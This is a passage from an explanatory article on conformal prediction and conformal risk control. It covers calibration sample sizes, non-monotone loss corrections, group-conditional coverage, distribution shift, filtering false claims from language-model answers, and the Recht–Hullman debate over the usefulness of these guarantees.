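The smaller numbers in the middle column provide less assurance. Suppose a user calibrates prediction sets with 999 examples and takes the highest score as the threshold. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the chance that the long-run miss rate exceeds one in a thousand is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%. With 2,302 examples, the same calculation gives 10%.

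These minimums also assume the best case, in which the calibration set contains no failures. A single failure raises the minimum for one in a thousand from 999 examples to 1,999 under conformal risk control, and from 2,302 to nearly 3,900 under Learn then Test with an exact binomial p-value. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), which derives the same zero-failure formula, notes that its own minimum of 45 examples for α = 0.05 is also a best case. A user of prediction sets can usually eliminate observed failures by choosing a more cautious setting, but the sets may then be too large to be useful.

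The alternative to labelling a million or more examples is to assume something about the failures nobody has seen. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) does this for flood forecasts, where regulators may demand confidence so high that the standard method returns infinitely wide intervals. The paper fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for tails, to the largest calibration scores and extrapolates beyond them. To be careful, it sets the threshold at the upper end of a confidence interval for the extrapolated value instead of at the best estimate.

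In their application to river flow, this achieved better coverage than the standard method. But their proof assumes that the confidence interval is correct, and the theory for such intervals is approximate in finite samples, so the result is no longer a distribution-free, finite-sample guarantee. This may be the best option available for very rare harms, but its reliability depends on how well the tail model fits where there is no data to check it.

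### Why the rule fails for non-monotone losses

Angelopoulos and colleagues show with a counterexample that their rule can fail badly if the loss isn't monotone. Suppose 100 settings each fail on any given example with probability 0.5, independently of one another, and one final setting never fails. The user has ten calibration examples and sets α = 0.2. The rule accepts a setting that fails on at most one of the ten, since (1+1)/11 is below 0.2 and (2+1)/11 is not.

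Each bad setting has only a 1.1% chance of doing this well. But with 100 of them, the chance that at least one does is 66%, and the rule will then choose a setting that fails half the time. The expected loss is 0.33, well above the limit of 0.2. With 1,000 bad settings, it is almost exactly 0.5. Angelopoulos and colleagues can bring the expected loss as close to B as they like by making the settings worse and more numerous.

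They also describe a repair that replaces each example's loss at λ with its highest loss at λ or any more cautious setting. The new loss is monotone, so the guarantee holds, but the new loss can be very pessimistic. For the earlier photograph with a false "cat" and a true "sofa", the list at λ = 0.5 is half false, but the repaired loss is 1 because the list at 0.7 is entirely false. If many photographs are like this, the method has to choose a very cautious threshold.

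### Stability in place of monotonicity

Angelopoulos proposed a more general repair in February 2026. The new argument depends on how much the choice of setting changes when one example leaves the calibration set. Let D be the calibration set plus the next example, n+1 examples in all, and let D₋ᵢ be the same data without example i. A is the procedure that the user runs on n examples, and A* is a reference procedure that runs on all n+1. Writing ℓᵢ for the loss on example i, A is *β-stable* with respect to A* if

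E[average of ℓᵢ(A(D₋ᵢ))] ≤ E[average of ℓᵢ(A*(D))] + β,

where both averages run over the n+1 examples. On the left, calibration never uses the example that supplies the loss. On the right, it always does.

By the theorem, if the reference procedure has an expected loss of at most α − β on the next example, the user's procedure has an expected loss of at most α. The proof again uses exchangeability. If neither procedure depends on the order of the examples, the next example is no different from any other, so its expected loss under the user's procedure equals the left side of the inequality.

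For monotone losses, the margin B/(n+1) makes the original rule stable with β = 0, which recovers the earlier guarantee. In the counterexample, β is large because removing one example can move the choice to a distant setting, where that example's loss is unrelated to its loss at the original setting.

Angelopoulos derives upper limits on β for several kinds of problem. In selective classification, where a model answers only above a confidence threshold, β is at most 2·max(α, 1−α)·E[K]/(n+1). K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one example is removed. If α = 0.1, n = 1,000 and K averages 3, the limit is about 0.005. K tends to be small when the model's confidence ranks its errors well.

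In practice, β is unknown, so Angelopoulos estimates it with the *bootstrap*. The procedure draws n+1 examples with replacement from the calibration set, calibrates with and without each one, records the average difference in loss, and repeats this many times. The user then runs the rule at α minus the estimate.

On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration examples and a required accuracy of 90% on the images the model answered, the estimate was 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% with the uncorrected rule and slightly above it with the corrected one. Learn then Test, with δ = 0.1, was much more conservative, and its results varied more. On polyp outlines, where the loss was the share of marked pixels that were healthy, the estimate was about 0.00007 and the correction made almost no difference.

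No theorem yet shows that the bootstrap estimate is large enough. Angelopoulos reports that it worked in these experiments and leaves a proof to future work. The theorem is exact for a known β, but a user who substitutes an estimate has good evidence, not a proof, that the limit holds. Learn then Test is more cautious partly because its guarantee is stronger, so the comparison doesn't show that it wastes data.

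### Corrections that don't rely on the bootstrap

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, avoid estimating stability. They assume independent examples and a finite list of m settings, the last of which has a true risk of at most α. They prove that the original rule's expected loss then exceeds α by no more than

D = B·√(ln(2m)/2n) + B/(2√(2n·ln(2m))).

The counterexample is dangerous mainly when the calibration set is small, because the excess shrinks as the calibration set grows and increases only with the logarithm of the number of settings. With 100 calibration examples instead of ten, the 1,000 bad settings above would almost never produce a false pass. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that this rule cannot avoid an excess of order √(ln(m)/n) in the worst case.

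A user can subtract D from α in advance if the last setting's risk is below the reduced limit. But the correction is large for small samples. With 100 settings and 1,000 examples, D is 0.056, which would reduce a limit of 0.1 to 0.044. In the same situation, Learn then Test with a Bonferroni correction accepts observed risks up to 0.068, although it doesn't limit the risk in the unlucky tenth of calibrations. With 10,000 examples, D falls to 0.018.

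Aldirawi and colleagues compared the methods on object detection in MS COCO, using a loss that penalised both missed objects and long lists. They used 200 thresholds, 2,500 calibration images, 800 test images and a risk limit of 0.33. The measured risk exceeded the limit in about 48% of 3,000 random splits under the original rule, 45% under the bootstrap-corrected rule and 1% under their own. The lists contained 5.1 objects on average under the original rule and 8.7 under theirs.

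The first two figures don't show that those methods failed, because their mean risks were close to 0.33 and an expected-loss guarantee allows about half of the splits to exceed that value. The test also doesn't quite meet the conditions of the new method's exact guarantee, because subtracting D leaves a limit of about 0.29 and the last setting had a measured risk of about 0.32. Aldirawi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that this condition holds.

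In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) reverse the direction of the search. Their rule starts at the most cautious setting and accepts a less cautious one only if every setting in between also passes, which prevents it from choosing an isolated setting that looks safe by luck. If a change of one unit in λ changes the loss by at most K, and replacing one calibration example moves the chosen λ by at most ε on average, the expected loss is at most α + Kε. They tested the rule on medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, removing doubtful claims to limit the share of false claims among the rest. It met every limit tested and kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test, often many more.

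Prinster and colleagues also apply the idea to replacing a trusted model with a newer one. They cap the ratio of the new model's probability for any output to the old model's, and calibrate the cap on data from the old model. The developer can compute both probabilities, so this version doesn't need an assumption about how smoothly the loss changes. In a test that imitated the design of biological molecules, the share of the unregulated model's proposals that violated the constraints rose above 80%, while calibration kept violations near the chosen limit. The theorem still includes a stability term and assumes exact weights for the old data. Calculating those weights takes too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

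An exact guarantee is possible when the system can fall back on an action that never fails. Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, study systems that follow an existing policy unless a score triggers a switch to a fallback. If the fallback can fail, more switches may increase the risk, and they prove only that the expected excess shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n under certain conditions. If it never fails, switching more often cannot increase the loss, so the loss is monotone again and the original guarantee holds for exchangeable data without correction.

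## What the guarantees leave out and how critics and defenders respond

All the guarantees so far bound an average over cases, and nearly all assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration data. Angelopoulos and Bates discuss both limitations in the *Gentle Introduction*, and most later criticism starts from one or the other.

### Coverage for one group or one patient

Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. The prediction sets always contain the true answer for people in group A and never do for people in group B. Coverage is 90%, as promised, but the method fails a tenth of the population completely. *Conditional coverage* would rule this out because it applies to each particular input:

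P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x.

Vovk proved in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, that no useful method can guarantee 1−α coverage at each individual input for every data distribution with a finite calibration set. The result applies when no single input value has a positive probability, as with detailed medical measurements. At almost every such input, a method with this guarantee must include each possible answer in its prediction set with probability at least 1−α. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the set would contain about 900 classes on average, no better than using random noise as the score. If the answer is a number, the interval must be infinitely wide at least 90% of the time.

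Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for each patient in any population, and one patient has exact measurements that nobody in the calibration set shares. A second population could be identical to the first except that everyone in a tiny region around this patient has some unlikely diagnosis y. A calibration set would almost never include anyone from that region, so the method would give nearly the same results for both populations. It must include y for this patient at least 90% of the time in the second population, so it must do the same in the first. The same reasoning applies to every other diagnosis. Assuming that similar patients have similar diagnoses would avoid this problem, but the guarantee would then no longer be distribution-free.

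The user can achieve coverage for a limited number of groups by calibrating separately within each group and applying to each new person the threshold for their group. If the model does badly on group B, that group's threshold rises until its prediction sets also contain the true answer 90% of the time. Those sets may be very large, but the doctor can at least see from their size that the model predicts poorly for these patients.

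A hospital might also want 95% coverage both for patients with cancer and for patients without it. Because the hospital doesn't yet know a new patient's diagnosis, it compares each candidate diagnosis with a threshold computed only from calibration patients who had that diagnosis.

Both approaches need more data. Of 1,000 random patients, about 100 belong to group B, so the standard deviation of that group's coverage is three percentage points instead of one. With 20 equal groups of 50 patients, the standard deviation is about four points, and the method would return every possible answer for any coverage target above about 98%. For a disease that affects one patient in a thousand, the hospital would need about a million random patients to collect the recommended 1,000 cases, unless it sought out cases.

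Separate calibration is also awkward when groups overlap, as smokers and people over 70 do. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, build on an earlier method by Gibbs and colleagues that handles overlapping groups together. It starts from the fact that exact conditional coverage is equivalent to

E[f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0

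for every function f of the input, where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the true answer and 0 otherwise. The method requires this only for a limited family of functions that the user chooses. If f is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, the equation says that coverage among smokers is 1−α.

To satisfy the equation, the method replaces the single threshold with a function g(x), fitted to the calibration scores by quantile regression. This regression penalizes a score above g(x) by 1−α per unit of distance and a score below it by α per unit. At α = 0.1, a score above the threshold incurs nine times the penalty of one equally far below, so the total penalty is smallest when about a tenth of the scores lie above. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, proves that quantile regression on held-out data gives the best possible worst-case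 guarantee for this kind of approximate conditional coverage.

The user still has to name the groups in advance. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore recommend measuring coverage in each group and reporting the lowest figure. They also say it is "non-negotiable in practical deployments" for prediction sets to be small for easy inputs and large for hard ones, although the coverage theorem doesn't ensure this.

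### Errors that the guarantee doesn't name

The toxic-comment detector described earlier had a 10% limit on false alarms and caught 70% of toxic comments. If 50 of every 1,000 comments are toxic, it would catch 35 and miss 15, and it could wrongly flag about 95 of the 950 harmless ones. The detector could therefore meet its guarantee even if nearly three quarters of the comments it flagged were harmless.

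The 10% limit on false alarms is also an average over languages, since the test comments came from Wikipedia discussion pages in several languages. One false alarm was an Italian complaint about how free the "free encyclopedia" really was. False alarms could be much more common in Italian than in Russian without exceeding the limit.

To limit misses, the user would also have to collect toxic comments and calibrate on them. Class-by-class calibration would give each comment the label "harmless", "toxic", both or neither, and a moderator could read those labelled both or neither. Each type of error would have its own limit, but with a weak model, most comments would go to the moderator. People also keep inventing new kinds of abuse, and the limit on misses would apply only to the kinds in the calibration set.

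### When the data change

Reweighting the calibration examples can restore the guarantee after *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and answers stays the same. In Angelopoulos and Bates's example, a hospital calibrates a model on MRI scans split evenly between infants and adults, then uses it on patients of whom only 5% are infants.

The correct weight for each scan is the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If only the age mix changed, the weight is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for an infant and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for an adult. Each adult's score therefore counts 19 times as much as each infant's when the hospital computes the threshold. Coverage again reaches 1−α, but it varies more between calibration sets. By the standard formula for weighted samples, 1,000 scans weighted this way are equivalent to about 550 unweighted ones. If 95% of the calibration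 scans had come from infants, they would be equivalent to only about 55.

The theorem assumes the weights are exact. A hospital can count infants and adults, but it can only estimate how much more common a particular kind of scan has become. Reweighting also can't help if the relationship between scans and diagnoses changes, for instance because a new disease produces familiar-looking scans.

For more general changes, Angelopoulos and Bates present a limit on how much coverage can fall. Let εᵢ be the *total variation distance* between the distributions of calibration example i and the new example. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If the user gives example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, then

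P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ w̃ᵢεᵢ, with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

With equal weights and a distance of 0.05 for every calibration example, the sum is just under 0.05. The theorem subtracts twice the sum, so guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to about 80%. This is pessimistic if all the calibration examples come from a single distribution. Coverage is then at least 85%, because a distance of 0.05 means that no event, including a miss, can become more than five percentage points more likely. The factor of two allows for calibration examples that each come from a different distribution.

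A user who expects gradual drift can give older examples less weight, such as by multiplying it by 0.99 for each step back in time. This reduces the loss from drift, but with that factor, a record of any length gives only as much information as about 200 equally weighted examples, so coverage would have a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

Angelopoulos and Bates tested a simpler version on temperature forecasts, using only a window of recent examples. It recovered quickly when the data moved to a period that the forecasting model had never seen, and it did better than the unweighted method. But they say there is no hope of measuring the total variation distance between successive weather observations, so they can't state a formal bound on coverage for their own example. Users generally can't observe the quantity that the theorem relates to lost coverage, so in practice they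 have to keep collecting labelled cases and check whether coverage has fallen.

### Filtering a language model's claims

Both limits matter for language models because people ask them about almost anything. Quach and colleagues' method returns several answers, at least one of which should be acceptable. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto instead proposed deleting doubtful claims from a single answer.

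1. Split each calibration answer into separate claims and label each claim true or false.
2. Give every claim a confidence score, such as how often it recurs when the model answers the same prompt again.
3. For each calibration answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim.
4. Sort these cut-offs and take the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold. Delete any claim in a new answer that scores below it.

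Suppose an answer contains three true claims, scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and a false one scored 0.6. The cut-off must be just above 0.6 to remove the false claim, so it also removes the true claim at 0.4. By the usual rank argument, the probability that a new filtered answer contains no false claims is at least 1−α. The method can always meet this target because it can delete the whole answer.

The first of two defects that Cherian and colleagues identify is that the guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average across prompts and not for each kind of prompt. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, for short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. They allowed each filtered biography up to three false claims because the confidence scores were poor on this task. Under Mohri and Hashimoto's method, the failure rate varied with the number of views each person's page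 received, and the guarantee was less reliable for obscure people. Cherian and colleagues fitted a threshold that depended on features of the prompt, which brought the failure rate close to its target at every level of popularity. Their filter kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

The second defect is that filtering removes too much. On medical questions, with a 90% guarantee of no false claims, filtering with Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score kept only 24% of the claims on average. Cherian and colleagues raised this to 39% by training a weighted combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible.

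They therefore also let the probability vary between prompts. For the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. Across the medical questions, the method chose probabilities between 50% and 85% to keep at least 70% of the claims in most answers. These probabilities were accurate on average. For example, about 70–75% of the answers labelled 70–75% contained no false claims. Knowing the probability is useful, but a hospital is unlikely to consider a 63% chance of an error-free answer safe.

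As with the X-ray reports, the guarantee covers only the errors that an automatic check detects. For the medical questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo checked whether a reference answer supported each claim, and language models had generated many of those answers.

Cherian and colleagues assume that new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) applies claim filtering to models that look up documents before they answer. When the calibration data came from a different distribution than the new prompts, filtering frequently missed its factuality target on all three datasets, which covered biographies, mathematics and general questions. Changing the model that scored the claims didn't solve the problem.

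Risk can exceed its limit when the developer rewords the instructions, even if the questions stay the same. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) studies a system that answers only when its uncertainty is below a calibrated threshold, with a risk limit of 10%. The measured risk was 7.8% after a switch to a formal academic style, but 20.3% after a switch to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, because the old threshold let through many answers about which the model was now uncertain. Recalibrating on the new prompt lowered the risk to 6.7% and took only a few hundred labelled examples, but somebody has to realise that a change of wording requires it.

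*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) finds a similar problem when the questions stay the same but the model's settings change. The experiments varied the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Across eight small models and four datasets, tests that used identical settings for calibration and deployment substantially overstated how reliable the models would be after the settings changed. Larger models may be less sensitive, but the theorem doesn't apply to them either once the settings differ from those used in calibration. The advice to recalibrate when the model changes therefore has to cover changes to prompts and settings too.

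### Recht's objections and Hullman's reply

Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned the value of conformal prediction in a series of blog posts in early 2024. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who studies how people use information about uncertainty, summarises his objections and replies to them in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024).

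One objection is that marginal coverage gives little information about any individual prediction. Recht argues that researchers confuse the probability that the algorithm is correct with the probability that a particular prediction is correct. Angelopoulos and Bates had already conceded this limit of marginal coverage in their example of two groups, and Shafer and Vovk had made a similar distinction in 2008.

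A commenter on Hullman's post warns that people may put too much trust in a set with only one answer. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients receive a single diagnosis, which is right for 510 of them, and the other 400 receive longer lists, which include the right diagnosis for 390. Overall coverage is 90%, but the single diagnoses are right only 85% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for sets of different sizes, which would reveal this gap.

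Hullman accepts that full conditional coverage is impossible but thinks Recht overlooks methods that provide conditional coverage for groups or classes. Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, faults some medical papers for promising personalised uncertainty or protection against any shift in the data, and some critics for judging the whole field by its simplest method. Even the most flexible methods require the user to specify which shifts to protect against.

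Recht also complains that researchers care more about guarantees than about whether the sets are narrow enough to use. He notes that two data points are enough for 95% coverage. In split conformal prediction, two calibration examples would produce a set containing every possible answer, so the guarantee would hold but the set would be useless. Angelopoulos and Bates also concede that sets can be useless when the scores are poor.

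Cotton (2026), in *Marginally Useful*, makes a more technical version of the complaint. Most applications pool the calibration errors from all inputs, which discards information about which inputs are harder to predict. Cotton accepts the coverage guarantee but proves that pooling necessarily causes a loss in the logarithmic score that more data can't remove. This score rewards a forecast for giving high probability to what happens.

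Another objection is that acting on predictions changes the data. If nurses give extra care to patients flagged by a model as likely to deteriorate, fewer of them will deteriorate, and the old calibration set will no longer represent the ward. The reweighting described above doesn't solve this, because treatment changes the relationship between the patient's condition and the outcome. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory to systems whose choices change the mix of inputs, such as one that decides which experiment to run next. Its tests used simulated optimisation and data-selection problems, which are much easier to model than a hospital ward.

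The *Gentle Introduction* doesn't answer Recht's remaining objection, which is about recourse, the ability to correct a bad decision later. "What matters is whether you can do something when your predictions are wrong," he writes. Recht argues that if a doctor can change the treatment next week, single predictions followed by corrections are enough for nearly optimal decisions.

Hullman replies that a doctor still has to choose something today, and that a list may remind a hurried doctor of a condition they would have missed. It could also distract the doctor with conditions that don't apply. The statistician Andrew Gelman adds that single predictions can't be enough in general. If a forecast gives a candidate 49% of the vote with a standard deviation of three points, reporting only that the candidate will lose hides a 37% chance of winning. Another commenter points out that many medical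 decisions are hard to recover from, because the options after a wrong diagnosis are usually worse. Recht's argument seems strongest for frequent, low-stakes decisions and weakest where mistakes are irreversible, where people most want a safety guarantee.

In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, an essay on why statistical rules tend to outperform clinicians, Recht (2025) emphasizes that people evaluate individual predictions and decisions only on average. A hospital that evaluates its doctors this way might reasonably want an average guarantee, but its patients have less reason to be satisfied with one.

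### From prediction sets to decisions

A prediction set doesn't specify which action to take. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) discusses a rule from Kiyani and colleagues for choosing the action whose worst outcome over the answers in the set is least bad. Under this rule, a patient whose set contains both heartburn and heart attack goes to hospital. With 90% coverage, the actual loss is no larger than this worst case at least 90% of the time.

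The rule's choice depends heavily on which outcomes the set leaves out. Suppose the set contains only heartburn, although a heart attack has a probability of 4%, and suppose a missed heart attack does 1,000 units of harm and a hospital visit does 5. The rule sends the patient home, at an expected harm of 40, because the set omits heart attack. Someone who knew the 4% probability would choose the hospital. The user could assign a larger loss to missed heart attacks, as Bates and colleagues did for strokes, but would have to do so before calibration.

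Experiments with people give prediction sets modest support. In a comment on Hullman's first post, one research team reported a preregistered randomised trial. People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given fixed-size sets with the same coverage, and the difference was statistically significant. This suggests that it helps when the size of the set reflects the difficulty of the case.

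Hullman (2024), in *conformal prediction and people*, describes an experiment with a stricter comparison. Participants labelled photographs with no help, with the model's top answer and its probability, with its top ten answers and their probabilities, or with a 95% conformal set. On photographs like those the model was trained on, the conformal sets offered little advantage over the other displays and sometimes reduced accuracy. The sets contained about 11 labels on average for easy images and 30 for hard ones.

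On altered photographs, people given conformal sets were slightly more accurate than people given the top answer or the top ten, even though the sets grew to about 17 labels for easy images and 61 for hard ones. Across all the altered images, the conformal sets' coverage fell below 95% but stayed above 80%, compared with 70% for the top ten and 43% for the top answer. But the conformal sets' coverage was still 95% on the images participants saw, so the experiment doesn't show how people would do with sets that fell short of their promised coverage. Hullman says the team would ideally have tested this.
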